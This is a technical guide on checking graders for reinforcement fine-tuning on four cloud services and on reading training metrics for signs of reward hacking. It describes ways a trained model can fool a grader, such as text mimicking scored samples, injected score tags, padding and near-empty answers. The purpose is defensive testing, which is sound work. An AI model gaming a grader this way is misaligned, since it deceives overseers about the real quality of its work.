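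**Text addressed to the judge.** The service inserts the model's answer directly into the judge's prompt. OpenAI's example puts it at the end, after several sample answers that each have a score such as "1.0 (fully correct)" beneath them. If the model's explanation ended with the same words, it would look like another sample that had already received full marks. Testing would be needed to find out whether GPT-4o would accept it, and the model would have to produce such text by chance before training could reinforce it. The advice in the table does not cover this risk either. Customers can clearly mark where the answer begins and ends, put the scoring instructions after it, and use code to reject answers that contain scoring language.

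Google's autorater can extract the score from the judge's reply by looking for a pair of tags, and it uses the last match. If the judge gives its score and then quotes an answer that contains the same tags, the service uses the number the trained model wrote as the score. Customers should tell the judge to put its score last and not to quote the answer after it.

OpenAI warns that models can exploit weaknesses in model graders, and suggests comparing the graders' scores with human experts' scores. Its *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) is a longer guide for developers who already know the basics. On its reference page, Microsoft warns only that model graders can give the same answer different scores.

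OpenAI's most detailed instructions are for writing the judge's prompt. It recommends "extremely detailed" prompts with step-by-step instructions and many examples, including great, fair and poor answers. The customer then collects answers that experts have graded and checks that the judge ranks them in the same order. This is a good test of whether the judge recognises quality, but a weaker test of whether a model can fool it, because experts and untrained models rarely write answers designed to win points. OpenAI tells customers to add edge cases as they discover them, but it is less work to write some before training, such as a padded answer, a false answer stated confidently and an answer that claims full marks for itself.

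## Tools for checking a grader before training

Before paying for a training job, a customer can run the grader on a few sample answers. OpenAI, Azure and Google Cloud each document an API call for this. The AWS page on Bedrock reward functions describes no test tool, but the grader is the customer's own Lambda function, so the customer can call it directly. These checks are good at catching graders that crash and, with more work, graders that rank answers badly. They test whether a grader can be exploited only if the customer supplies answers designed to exploit it.

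### The validate and run calls

OpenAI and Azure both have two calls for testing graders, "validate" and "run". OpenAI still listed them in November 2026, but it is retiring graders along with fine-tuning, so the calls now matter mostly to Azure customers.

The validate call checks a grader's configuration before a job starts. It should catch the use of "neq" for the "not equal" check, an error that appears in OpenAI's own guide. The August 2026 version of the guide uses "ne" in the template but "neq" in the explanation below it, and the technical reference accepts only "ne".

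The run call takes the grader, one row of data with the reference answer, and one sample answer. It scores the answer and returns:

- the reward
- the separate scores, if the grader combines several
- 11 yes/no error flags, such as a crash in the Python code, a refusal by the judge or a mistake in the formula
- the running time and the number of tokens the judge used

The separate scores show where a reward came from. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model extracts a name and an email address, and the reward is the average of the two scores. A reward of 0.5 can come from a correct email with a useless name, or from a perfect name with the wrong email.

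The error flags matter because, at OpenAI, a reward of 0 can mean either that the answer was wrong or that the grader failed. A customer who looks only at the reward could mistake a broken grader for a strict one, so the first test should use an answer that is certainly right.

Customers can get a rough cost for the judge by multiplying the token count by the number of answers they expect to grade. On Azure, this cost counts towards the $5,000 at which the service pauses a job.

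A grader can run without errors and still give scores that don't make sense. OpenAI's sample code for a Python grader uses a text-similarity measure to compare the sample answer "fuzzy wuzzy was a bear" with the reference "fuzzy wuzzy had no hair". The measure's formula gives about 0.76 out of 1 even though the answer states a different fact, and this mismatch would not cause an error.

*What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (Muralidharan, 2025) presented Azure's validation call as a way to "fail fast". As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Validate a grader* lists text matches, similarity scores, Python code, model judges and multigraders as accepted types. It omits endpoint graders, the private-preview option in which Azure calls a program on the customer's own server. Customers who use endpoint graders should send test requests to their server themselves.

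Azure customers can easily miss both calls, because Microsoft does not mention them on its main RFT page (May 2026). OpenAI's sample code for a model judge uses o4-mini, which Microsoft does not list as a grader, so Azure customers also need to change that code. The test should use the same judge model and version as the training job.

### Checking a judge against expert rankings

OpenAI's main test for a model judge compares its scores with expert judgement. The customer collects prompts, answers from models and from experts, and the grade each answer deserves. If the experts prefer answer 1 to answer 2 and answer 2 to answer 3, the judge's scores should rank the answers in the same order.

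An ordering test suits GRPO, Bedrock's training method, because GRPO uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Scoring every answer 0.1 too high does no harm as long as no score hits the top of the scale, but scoring a weak answer above a strong one trains the model in the wrong direction. The experts should therefore rank several answers to each prompt, because GRPO doesn't compare answers to different prompts.

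A judge that scored at random would put three answers in the right order one time in six, so one set of three answers proves little. With 20 prompts and three answers each, it would get about three orders right. The customer can also count how many pairs of answers the judge orders correctly. Random scoring would get about half of them right.

OpenAI also asks customers to check that the grading is stable by scoring the same answer more than once. If an answer gets 0.6 on one attempt and 0.8 on the next, the judge cannot reliably distinguish it from an answer that deserves 0.7. Setting the judge's temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) to 0 reduces this variation, but OpenAI does not allow temperature changes for reasoning models. For those models, repeated scoring is the simplest way to measure the variation.

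*How to build effective reward functions with AWS Lambda*, an AWS blog article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, also advises customers to evaluate the judge first, to make sure its grades are stable and match human preferences. It does not describe a procedure, but OpenAI's ordering test works for a Bedrock judge too.

### Microsoft's calibration script

Microsoft's *finetuning* skill for AI coding assistants includes a script that finds the best pass threshold for an RFT grader, which is the score at which an answer counts as a pass. The script targets a threshold that the untrained model fails to reach 25–50% of the time, the rate Microsoft recommends so that most prompts produce both passes and failures.

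The target covers how many answers fail, but not which ones. Suppose the untrained model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are good. One grader passes exactly those 60. Another passes 40 good answers and 20 bad ones. Both graders fail 40% of the answers and so meet the target, but a third of the answers the second grader passes are bad. A customer can catch this by reading a sample of the answers that passed and failed.

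The failure rate is also a poor guide to rare exploits. Lyu and colleagues measured about one exploitable answer in 9,200 from their unaltered model. At that rate, a calibration run with 1,000 answers would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

It is also unclear whether the threshold changes what the model learns. In OpenAI's example with the name and email address, the name grader has a pass threshold of 0.9 but still returns a score from 0 to 1. That suggests the threshold affects only which answers count as passes in reports, and Azure's graders use nearly the same format. A customer can settle this by using the run call to score an answer just below the threshold. If the reward is the raw score, raising the threshold will not make the grader stricter in training.

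The package also has a separate script for validating RFT data files, according to Kortix's *finetuning*, a copy from July 2026. Microsoft also tells customers to evaluate the untrained model first. Customers can reuse that model's answers to calibrate the grader.

### Testing a Lambda function on Amazon

In May 2026, AWS's page on Bedrock reward functions specified their input and output format but described no dedicated way to test them. A function receives a list of rows, each with the conversation and the customer's reference data, and returns a score for each row. It can also return separate measures such as accuracy. A customer can test a function by writing a few rows in this format and calling the function with them.

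AWS gives more testing advice for SageMaker AI. *RFT evaluation* (January 2026) tells customers to try a reward function on sample data before deploying it. *Running evaluations and interpreting results* (January 2026) has a debugging checklist that covers permissions, data formats and error logs. Bedrock customers can follow most of this advice, but they may need to make a renamed copy of their function because SageMaker evaluations require "SageMaker" in the function's name.

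The code in the AWS blog article shows why this testing is worthwhile. The article covers both Bedrock and SageMaker AI, and the first of its two sample functions is a rule-based grader that checks whether the model correctly labelled a text as positive, negative or neutral. The function looks for the reference answer at the top level of each row, but on the Bedrock page AWS puts it one level down, under "metadata", so the function would crash on a row in the Bedrock format.

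The same function can also grade an answer wrongly without crashing. If it finds no answer in the expected format, it searches the text for "positive", "negative" and "neutral", in that order, and takes the first match. "This review is not positive, it is negative" therefore counts as "positive", and would earn full marks on a positive review and nothing on a negative one.

The second sample, which the article says also grades sentiment, uses a model judge, but it extracts a number from the model's answer before calling the judge. For "The sentiment is positive", it finds no number and returns 0. If the sentence ends with a full stop, it sends the judge only the full stop. Right and wrong answers would therefore score about the same, and the model would learn little from training. The function raises no error, so a customer who checked only that it ran would probably miss the problem, but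 scoring one correct answer would reveal it.

Lambda functions can write logs to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. The article includes queries that find answers with a reward of 0, count the answers in each score range, and list calls that took more than five seconds. The queries also work on test calls if the function logs its scores. A test with 50 answers of known quality should show a spread of scores, and many zeros would point to a fault like the one above.

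### Testing a reward on Google Cloud

Customers can test a reward with Google's validation call before creating a job. According to Google's *Interface ValidateRewardParameters* (June 2026), the customer supplies the reward configuration, one example from the data and one sample response. The call accepts a single reward or a weighted combination, so it covers Google's built-in text matches and model judge as well as the customer's own code.

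For customers who run their grader on Cloud Run, the validation call can also return a debugging message that their program writes in an optional text field, according to Google Cloud's technical reference (October 2026). The program could use this field to report the score before Google clips it to between −1 and 1, and the rule that produced it. This would reveal a judge that gives scores outside that range.

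Each call tests one response, so checking how a grader ranks responses takes several calls. An empty response is a useful test. In Google's sample Python grader, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, but the code crashes if the response has no text. Google's entry for this type of grader does not give the reward for a crash. If it is 0, as it is at OpenAI, an empty response would score higher than a wrong answer. The customer can prevent this by having the code return −1 for an empty response.

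A new customer may not come across the validation call, because Google Cloud's November 2026 quickstart goes directly from the reward configuration to creating a job.

### Where the grader runs and how it fails

The table compares the environments that run the customer's code. The OpenAI entries are from August and November 2026, and the Amazon entries combine the May 2026 Bedrock page with the AWS article.

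| | Where the code runs | Limits | What happens on an error | Information for debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Provider's sandbox, without network access | 2 minutes, 2 GB of memory, 2 processor cores | The answer gets 0 | Error flags and running time from the run call |
| Azure (May 2026) | Provider's sandbox, without network access; customer's server in private preview | 2 minutes, 2 GB of memory, 1 processor core | Too many exceptions make the job fail | Result of the run call |
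| Amazon Bedrock | Customer's Lambda function | 3 seconds by default, up to 15 minutes | AWS retries the call, then sends an error message after three failed retries | CloudWatch logs |
| Google Cloud (October 2026) | Provider's sandbox without internet access, or customer's Cloud Run service | None listed for the sandbox | Not covered in the technical reference | Customer's own message, on Cloud Run |

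A sandbox makes a grader easier to reproduce because the code cannot depend on an outside service that changes during the job, and OpenAI and Microsoft list fixed versions of the libraries available to it. Blocking outside services also rules out some useful checks. For example, a grader for an agent that updates customer records might need to query a test database to check that a record changed. A Lambda function or a Cloud Run service can do this.

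Customers who run the grader themselves are also responsible for its security. If the grader runs code written by the model, that code executes in the customer's cloud account with the grader function's permissions. The AWS article recommends granting a function that calls a judge model only the permissions it needs. Limiting permissions matters much more when the function runs model-written code.

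Moving a Python grader from OpenAI to Azure can cause a timeout because Azure provides one processor core instead of two. A grader that keeps both cores busy for 90 seconds at OpenAI could need three minutes on Azure, which is over the limit. Lambda's default limit of three seconds is more likely to cause trouble, especially for a function that calls a judge. The AWS article recommends 60 seconds, but its sample judge code can take longer than that. When the judge service rejects a call because of heavy traffic, the code waits one second and tries again, doubling the wait after each further rejection. The first six waits total 63 seconds, so the function would time out before returning a score.

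How a provider handles grader errors also affects what the model learns. OpenAI lets a job continue with a faulty grader and treats every answer that triggers the fault as wrong. Azure gives a clearer warning, because it stops the job if the grader fails often. However, customers who follow Microsoft's advice to catch every error lose that warning.

Returning 0 after an error makes sense if the answer caused the error, for example by not being in the required format, but it is a mistake if the network failed or the judge was overloaded. Suppose eight answers to a prompt all deserve 0.9, but the judge is unavailable for one of them and the code returns 0. Under GRPO that answer gets an advantage of −2.6, so training strongly discourages a good answer. The sample error handler in the AWS article returns 0 in this way after three failed attempts. On Bedrock it would be better to let such errors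 reach AWS's own retry system, which handles temporary failures. On Azure, where exceptions count towards a failed job, the code can retry within the two-minute limit and should log an answer as wrong only after retrying.

Before training, the customer can use the tests to separate the two kinds of error. A test version of the grader that doesn't catch exceptions will show all of them, and the customer can decide which ones deserve a 0.

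### Trying to fool the grader

Another AWS article, reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, warns that a subtly wrong reward can teach the wrong behaviour while every training curve looks healthy. That makes it important to look for exploits before training, but none of the calls or scripts above writes bad answers for the customer to try on the grader.

A customer can test a grader with about ten typical prompts. For each one, the customer collects an honest but mediocre answer and writes several bad ones that might score well. The bad answers could include one that lists every option, one that repeats the reference wording but reverses its meaning, one padded with irrelevant detail, and an empty one. A language model can suggest more if the customer gives it the grader and asks for high-scoring answers that don't do the task. The customer then scores all the answers with the run call, the Lambda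 function or Google's validation call. If a bad answer beats the mediocre one, the grader needs fixing.

A customer needs to test a deterministic grader on each bad answer only once, but should repeat the test for a model judge because its verdict can vary. If the judge rejects a bad answer 50 times out of 50, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level. If 1% of the model's answers used the same trick and each training step had 256 answers, a 6% acceptance rate would produce one undeserved reward about every six or seven steps. By Lyu and colleagues' measure, that is a tenth of the exposure from a trick that works 60% of the time, but it could still matter on hard prompts.

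The test covers only tricks that someone has thought of, and training may produce others. But a hundred calls to a grader cost very little compared with a training job.

| Check | Does the grader run? | Does it rank answers correctly? | Does it resist a bad answer written to score well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate call (OpenAI, Azure) | Checks the configuration only | No | No |
| Run call (OpenAI, Azure) | Yes, for the answers tried | Only if the customer compares several answers | Only if the customer supplies the bad answer |
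| Expert ranking test (OpenAI) | Yes, for the answers tried | Yes, if it covers enough prompts | Only if the ranking includes such answers |
| Calibration script (Microsoft) | Partly, since an extreme failure rate can reveal a fault | No | No |
| Direct call to the Lambda function (Amazon Bedrock) | Yes, for the answers tried | Only if the customer compares several answers | Only if the customer supplies the bad answer |
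| Reward validation call (Google Cloud) | Yes, for one answer per call | Only if the customer compares several calls | Only if the customer supplies the bad answer |

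## Warning signs in the training metrics

During a job, all four services show customers the mean reward on training and validation prompts, but a successful exploit can raise both. Other metrics can hint at an exploit, especially the separate scores inside a combined grader and the length of the answers. These metrics also change in healthy jobs, so a change doesn't prove reward hacking, but it is a reason to read the model's answers.

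### What each service shows

OpenAI (June 2026) reports two main metrics. The training reward is the mean score of all answers sampled in one training step, and the validation reward is the mean score on the validation prompts. Each step uses different prompts, so OpenAI warns that training rewards from different steps are not directly comparable. If the grader combines several scores, OpenAI also plots each one. It also counts reasoning tokens, which the model uses to work through a problem before it answers.

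Microsoft (May 2026) lists the same rewards and token counts for Azure. Each Azure job also has a linked evaluation, which runs on the validation prompts at an interval the customer can set. GinaLee (2025) explains in *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning* that Azure added this feature because customers could previously evaluate only finished jobs, so reward hacking could waste a lot of time and money before anyone noticed.

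AWS's *Monitor your RFT training job*, a January 2026 draft for the European Sovereign Cloud, lists Bedrock's graphs of training loss, rewards, accuracy and the difference in reward between good and bad answers. It does not explain how to recognise reward hacking. Two AWS blog posts go further. *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*, from March 2026, walks through one job, and *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*, from April, is a guide to best practices.

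AWS's clearest warning about reward hacking is in the April post, which describes training rewards climbing while human evaluation scores fall or level off. Comparing the two is the right test, but Bedrock's graphs show only the training rewards, so the customer has to collect the human scores.

Google Cloud (November 2026) has a monitoring page for each job, with charts of training and evaluation rewards, answer length and other metrics. Its guidance on reading the charts is on a separate page, "Metrics and monitoring". Google's rewards can also be negative, which affects how to read the mean. Google's sample Python grader scores answers 1 or −1, so a mean reward of 0.5 means that 75% of answers passed.

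| Metric | Service | Documented reading |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | All four | Azure and Bedrock: should rise over the job. OpenAI and Bedrock: swings between steps are normal |
| Validation reward | All four | OpenAI: more stable than the training reward. Bedrock: should rise more slowly than the training reward |
| Reward for each grader | OpenAI | Can reveal overfitting to one grader |
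| Reasoning tokens | OpenAI, Azure | The model may use fewer for the same reward, or more for a higher one |
| Answer length | Bedrock, Google Cloud | Bedrock: gradual change is healthy, a sudden spike suggests a loop or failure, and explosive growth with rising reward suggests reward hacking |
| Policy entropy | Bedrock | Should decline gently to a plateau; a sharp drop to near zero suggests that the model repeats one response |
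| Gradient norm | Bedrock | Sustained growth or extreme spikes suggest instability |
| Mean advantage | Bedrock | Near zero means that rewards match the predicted level |
| Grader errors | OpenAI | A few are normal early on; many suggest a wrong answer format or a faulty grader |

Policy entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For one token it is $-\sum p \log p$, where $p$ is the probability of each candidate. It is zero when one candidate has all the probability. The gradient norm is the overall size of the change that a training step calculates for the model's weights.

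Customers can ignore the mean advantage when training with GRPO, the method AWS names. GRPO's advantages add up to zero in every group by definition, so the mean stays close to zero whether the model is improving, stuck or exploiting the grader. AWS treats a value near zero as a sign that a "critic", a model that predicts rewards, is well calibrated, but GRPO has no critic.

### AWS's maths run

The March post describes training gpt-oss-20B on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The grader gives 1 if the final number is correct and 0 otherwise. The job makes one pass through the data in 67 steps, with four prompts per step. AWS reports that the reward rose from about 0.56 to between 0.85 and 0.97 by the middle of training, while the answers became shorter.

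The early figure is less certain than it looks. AWS also prints the metrics for step 4, where the reward was 0.4375. That is consistent with 14 right answers out of 32, with eight answers for each prompt. With so few answers, chance alone can change the reward a lot between steps. If the model were truly right 91% of the time, one standard error would be about 0.05, so rewards from 0.85 to 0.97 could come from a model that has stopped improving. Answers to the same prompt tend to pass or fail together, which makes the swings larger. Averaging ten steps would give a steadier figure. The overall rise is still too large and lasts too long to be noise.

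Overfitting is also an unlikely explanation, although the job had no validation file. In a single pass, the model answers each prompt before any update has used it, so it cannot have memorised the answers from this training file. With more passes, it could. AWS's April post says models trained on small datasets often keep improving through 6 to 12 passes.

It is harder to tell what the model learned. AWS's curve is better evidence of real progress than a similar curve from a model judge, because a grader that compares the final number with a reference is difficult to fool. But the prompt also asks for the answer in a fixed place, so the reward can rise as the model learns to put it there. If the untrained model solved 85% of the problems but put a third of its right answers where the grader couldn't find them, its reward would start at about 0.57 and could reach 0.85 without any gain in maths.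 The curve can't separate this from better reasoning, and it doesn't measure the quality of the working, which the grader ignores.

Logging accuracy and format compliance separately would help. *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument* describes a small GSM8K experiment that did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using 100 training problems and testing on 50 problems every 20 steps. The prompt asked for the answer between two tags, so the author could measure each skill separately. The author expected the easier reward to dominate and suppress the other, but both improved. A customer can do the same by having the grader log, but not reward, whether the right number appears anywhere in the answer.

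AWS's April post shows another GSM8K run, this time with a validation file. The training reward rose from about 0.5 to between 0.8 and 0.9. The validation reward climbed steeply for about 40 steps, then levelled off near 0.88. Because the two curves stay close together, AWS reasonably concludes that the model was generalising rather than memorising. However, the curves would also stay close if the model had learned a trick that works on every prompt.

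### Why both rewards can rise together

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are right before training and none exploit the grader, so the training and validation rewards are both 0.40. Later in the job, half the answers exploit the grader, and half of the rest are right.

| | Before training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that exploit the grader | 0% | 50% |
| Right answers | 40% | 25% |
| Wrong answers that the grader rejects | 60% | 25% |
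| Training reward | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Validation reward | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| True quality | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Both curves have almost doubled and there is no gap between them, but the model now gives fewer right answers than before training.

If $e$ is the share of answers that exploit the grader and $a$ is the share of the other answers that are right, then

$$\text{reward} = e + (1-e)\,a \qquad \text{true quality} = (1-e)\,a$$

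The reward overstates quality by $e$. A reward of 0.75 could come from a model that is right 75% of the time without exploiting the grader, from the mixture in the table, or from a model that exploits the grader in 75% of its answers and gets the rest wrong. The validation reward cannot distinguish these cases.

The same problem affects automatic decisions based on the validation reward. Bedrock's early stopping, which AWS turns on by default, ends a job when validation results stop improving. As the model uses an exploit more often, the validation reward keeps rising and the job continues. The reward would level off only after the model had learned the exploit thoroughly.

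### What a gap between the curves means

Microsoft tells Azure customers that if the training and validation rewards diverge significantly, the model may be reward hacking and the grader needs more engineering. AWS's *Monitoring RFT training*, which covers SageMaker AI, tells customers to compare the same two rewards to detect overfitting. Overfitting is the better default explanation for a gap, because memorised answers raise only the training reward, while exploiting the grader usually raises both.

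Suppose the model has memorised the answers to half the training prompts, and gets 40% of the other training prompts and 40% of the validation prompts right. The training reward is then 0.70 and the validation reward 0.40. More training prompts or fewer passes through the data would help here, but rewriting the grader would not help much.

Microsoft's interpretation is right when the training data contain a shortcut that the validation data lack. If 80% of the training labels are "yes" but only half the validation labels are, always answering "yes" earns 0.80 in training and 0.50 in validation. Customers can build a validation file in which likely shortcuts fail by balancing the labels, changing the order of answer options, and leaving out any wording that gives away the answer in the training prompts. This catches only shortcuts in the data, not flaws in the grader.

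A gap between training and validation reward can also mean very little. OpenAI's guide prints the metrics from a real job at step 10 of 20, where the training reward was 0.42 and the validation reward was 0.675. The validation prompts were probably easier, since the model used 3,330 reasoning tokens on an average training answer and only 1,949 on an average validation answer, but a customer who followed Microsoft's sentence literally might suspect reward hacking.

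The validation figure is also imprecise because it is based on 20 answers, according to the token counts. If scores were pass/fail, there were 500 training answers, and the true training and validation rewards were both 0.675, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 0.10 in about a third of comparisons. With 200 validation answers, this would happen in about 1%. These rates assume that the answers are independent, so false alarms would be more common if several answers came from the same prompt. On Azure, customers can raise the number of evaluation samples in the job settings.

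A change in the gap between training and validation scores is more informative than the gap's size, so customers should score both files with the untrained model first. If validation scores were 0.25 higher before training and are still 0.25 higher at step 10, the gap is not a warning sign. A gap that opens during training is worth investigating.

### How quality can fall while the reward climbs

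In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a proxy reward and true quality separate during training. Human judgement was too expensive for the number of scores they needed, so they used a large reward model, called the gold model, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then trained language models to please the smaller ones. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward roughly followed

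$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. The distance $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained and starting models, which measures how much their answer probabilities differ. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of giving an answer to the starting model's, averaged over answers from the trained model.

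When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, true quality rises, peaks and then falls. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant, about 2.72. The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is 2.72 times as far from the starting model as the peak. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain is 1.0 at a distance of 1, peaks at about 1.36 at a distance of 2.72, falls to about 0.98 at a distance of 5, and reaches zero at 7.39. The smaller model's reward kept climbing after the gold reward had peaked, so the reward curve did not show that training had gone too far.

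A customer cannot use the formula to decide when to stop training, because it requires the KL divergence, which is not among the metrics that OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS list for their hosted services. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, written for people who run their own reinforcement learning, recommends watching KL divergence alongside the mean reward. Even with the KL divergence, the customer would need a separate measure of true quality at several points to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

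The formula was also fitted to one kind of experiment, in which all the graders were learned reward models, so it is a better guide to jobs with a model judge than to jobs with a code check. It cannot be literally true at zero distance, where its slope is infinite. More recent work suggests that the details of the grader matter too. Under Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure, two jobs at the same distance from their starting models could differ greatly in quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, real gains and exploitation grew together, which fits the rising part of the curve.

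Reward gains late in a long job may not reflect real improvement, so extending a job because the reward is still rising is a bad idea unless a measure other than the grader also shows improvement.

### One score rising alone

OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS do not give false-alarm rates for any of their metrics, so customers have to judge each warning sign by how easily a healthy job could produce it.

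For a combined grader, the separate scores are the most useful ones to check. In OpenAI's compliance example, suppose the label score stays at 0.60 during training while the explanation score rises from 0.40 to 0.90. The overall reward, the average of the two, rises from 0.50 to 0.75 even though the labels are no better. The model may have learned to write good explanations, or only explanations that the judge scores highly.

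The two averages can narrow this down. Let $L$ be the share of answers with the right label, and $E$ the mean explanation score. Even if every answer with a right label had a perfect explanation, the mean explanation score of the answers with wrong labels would be at least

$$\frac{E - L}{1 - L}$$

In this example, that is (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.75, which OpenAI's judge prompt defines as "mostly correct". The judge therefore gives high marks to explanations that accompany the wrong label, a strong sign that the judge or the reference labels need checking. The calculation works whenever one score is pass/fail and the other runs from 0 to 1. It is uninformative when $E$ is below $L$, because the right answers could account for all the credit.

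One score rising alone is a weaker sign of reward hacking if there is no contradiction of this kind. One part of a task is often easier to learn than another, and a label score that starts at 0.95 has little room to rise. It is best to compare the scores on validation prompts, because the training prompts change with every step.

The overall reward can differ from the grader's mean score even when a job has only one grader. In OpenAI's example job, the overall training reward was 0.422 and the only grader's mean was 0.447. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but the figures would fit if the grader scored 501 of 510 answers and the other nine counted as −1. If that is what happened, the overall reward could rise just because fewer answers went unscored. OpenAI's error metrics can reveal a similar effect. If 30% of answers initially fail to parse and earn 0, a model that is right on 60%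 of the others scores 0.42, and fixing the format alone would raise this to 0.60.

Bedrock customers can log separate scores from their own Lambda function. It also helps to log how many answers earn high, middling and low rewards, as AWS recommends for SageMaker AI. A mean reward of 0.5 can come from half the answers being right and half wrong, or from every answer earning exactly 0.5 with the same trick.

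### Answer length, reasoning and entropy

The clearest metric-based sign of reward hacking that AWS describes is answer length growing explosively while the reward rises. This pattern is consistent with a judge that prefers long answers. AWS suggests a strict length penalty if needed, which can stop the padding but also makes length less useful as a warning. If the judge also rewards a confident tone, the model can exploit that while answer length stays flat.

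The maximum answer length can hide this sign, because once growing answers reach the limit, their average length levels off just below it and can look stable. AWS says a limit of 1,024 tokens is usually enough for simple tasks and recommends more than 4,096 for coding or long texts. WalkingLabs' *B.4 Training Metrics Glossary* lists a separate metric for the share of answers cut off at the limit. Bedrock customers can calculate a similar figure in the Lambda function by counting answers close to the maximum.

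Shorter answers are harder to interpret. In AWS's April maths run, the average length fell from about 625 to 400 tokens as the reward rose, which AWS took to mean that the model was solving problems more efficiently. WalkingLabs warns that a rising reward with collapsing length can indicate reward hacking. Both can be right, because a grader that checks only the final answer lets a model leave out redundant working but also working that the reader needs. AWS presents its run as healthy, but the 36% drop would have set off an alarm for any 30% change in length. A fall to a few tokens is much more suspicious, because some of the tricks Lyu and colleagues studied are little more than a single character or phrase.

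Changes in the number of reasoning tokens give many false alarms, by the providers' account. OpenAI says the average often changes drastically during training, and Microsoft says it typically rises and falls. Validation figures are easier to read here too, because the prompts stay the same. A sharp fall matters most on hard prompts that the model suddenly starts to pass, because real progress on them would more often need at least as much reasoning as before.

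A collapse in entropy can mean that the model has settled on one response. Under GRPO, the model can then get stuck, because identical answers normally earn the same reward and so provide no training signal. But low entropy is normal in some tasks, such as choosing a one-word label, and it does not indicate whether the repeated answer is right.

Entropy has no reliable threshold either. AWS calls values between 0.8 and 1.1 healthy in its April run, but the March run was at 0.62 by step 4 and still reached high rewards. Customers should look for a sudden change in entropy within a job.

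The gradient norm is useful for spotting an unstable job, but you can't use it to tell an exploit from a real success, because the update is computed the same way for both.

### Reading answers when a sign appears

The quickest way to check a warning sign is to read answers that scored well. In the example with rewards of 0.75, half of all answers exploit the grader, but two-thirds of the passing answers do. Even if only 10% of the passing answers exploit the grader, a random sample of 30 passing answers has a 96% chance of including at least one exploit. The reader still has to recognise it, which is easy when the answer is just "{" and much harder when it is a persuasive explanation of a false claim.

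Customers should also read the model's answers to the same prompts before training, because a habit that appears only in the later answers is more likely to have been learned from the grader. On Azure, the linked evaluation keeps the prompts, answers and grades from each checkpoint. On Bedrock, the customer's Lambda function receives all the answers and can save a sample of them with their scores. A customer who runs a grader on Google's Cloud Run can do the same. Customers should set up this logging before the job starts, since the graphs do not keep the answers that produced an early jump in reward.

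## Held-out evaluation, checkpoints and release checks

All four services can score a model during training on prompts held out of training. But the training grader produces these scores, so a model that exploits the grader usually scores well on those prompts too. The companies' main RFT pages describe no test for grader exploitation. OpenAI blocks the release of models that produce too much harmful content, but that check doesn't measure whether answers are correct. Customers therefore have to check for reward hacking themselves before release.

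### Validation, test and trusted evaluation

Customers can use held-out prompts in three ways, which the services' documents do not always keep apart.

| | When the customer uses the prompts | What scores the answers | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Throughout training, to follow progress and choose a checkpoint | Training grader | Memorised training answers |
| Test with the training grader | Once, after choosing a checkpoint | Training grader | Memorised answers, and a checkpoint that did well on validation by luck |
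| Trusted evaluation | Before release, and ideally during training | Experts, or another measure of real quality | Reward hacking as well |

OpenAI (June 2026) calls the same file a "validation split" and a "test dataset", and its sample request submits it as "validation_file". Later it advises customers to pause a job and try the model on a "held-out test set". That should be a different file, because the job has already used the validation file at every validation step. A customer who misses this could think that the platform has already tested the model independently.

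A separate test set is useful even with the same grader, because choosing the best of several checkpoints favours those that scored well by luck. Suppose a job produces ten checkpoints, each with a true pass rate of 68%, and scores each on 20 answers, the number in OpenAI's example job. The best of the ten will score about 84% on average. With 1,000 answers per checkpoint, it will score about 70%. Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts removes this bias, but doesn't correct for a flawed grader.

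### What each service requires

| Service | Validation file | Automatic scoring during the job | Size of the validation file |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (June 2026) | Compulsory | At each validation step | Up to 1,000 examples, against 50,000 for training |
| Azure (May 2026) | Compulsory | At an interval the customer can set | No limit on the reference page; customers can set the number of evaluation samples |
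| Amazon Bedrock (August 2026) | Optional in at least some jobs | Validation rewards, if the customer supplies a file | No limit on the main page |
| Google Cloud (October and November 2026) | Included in the sample job; the API reference does not mark it as required or optional | Once per pass through the data by default | Limits are on a separate page about datasets |

The maths job in AWS's March 2026 walkthrough, described earlier, ran without a validation file, so Bedrock doesn't always require one. Customers should still supply one, because without it they can't see the sign of overfitting that AWS describes.

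Google Cloud marks the validation file as optional for supervised tuning but doesn't mark it as optional or required for reinforcement tuning. The training file has no such label for reinforcement tuning either, so customers can't infer much from the omission about whether the validation file is required.

Google's default of one evaluation per pass can be too infrequent for a large dataset. The sample job in Google Cloud's quickstart evaluates the model and saves a checkpoint every five steps, so each checkpoint has its own validation reward. With 320 training prompts and the sample's batch size of 32, one pass takes ten steps. The job's 15 passes would produce 30 evaluations instead of the default 15.

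Google's API reference gives an unreliable formula for planning these intervals. It multiplies the number of passes by the answers per prompt and divides by the number of prompts, which gives 0.75 steps for this job. Multiplying passes by prompts and dividing by batch size gives a more plausible 150.

Azure sets the evaluation interval and the number of samples if the customer doesn't. Microsoft suggests using the results to decide whether to stop a job early, but evaluating more often helps only if someone reads the model's answers.

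### Google's optional evaluation service

Google sells a separate evaluation service that can score a tuned model on criteria other than the training reward. The API reference lists results from exact matches, BLEU, ROUGE, custom code and model judges, including judges that compare a candidate with a baseline. A customer could use the service to check whether a different measure also improves as the reward rises.

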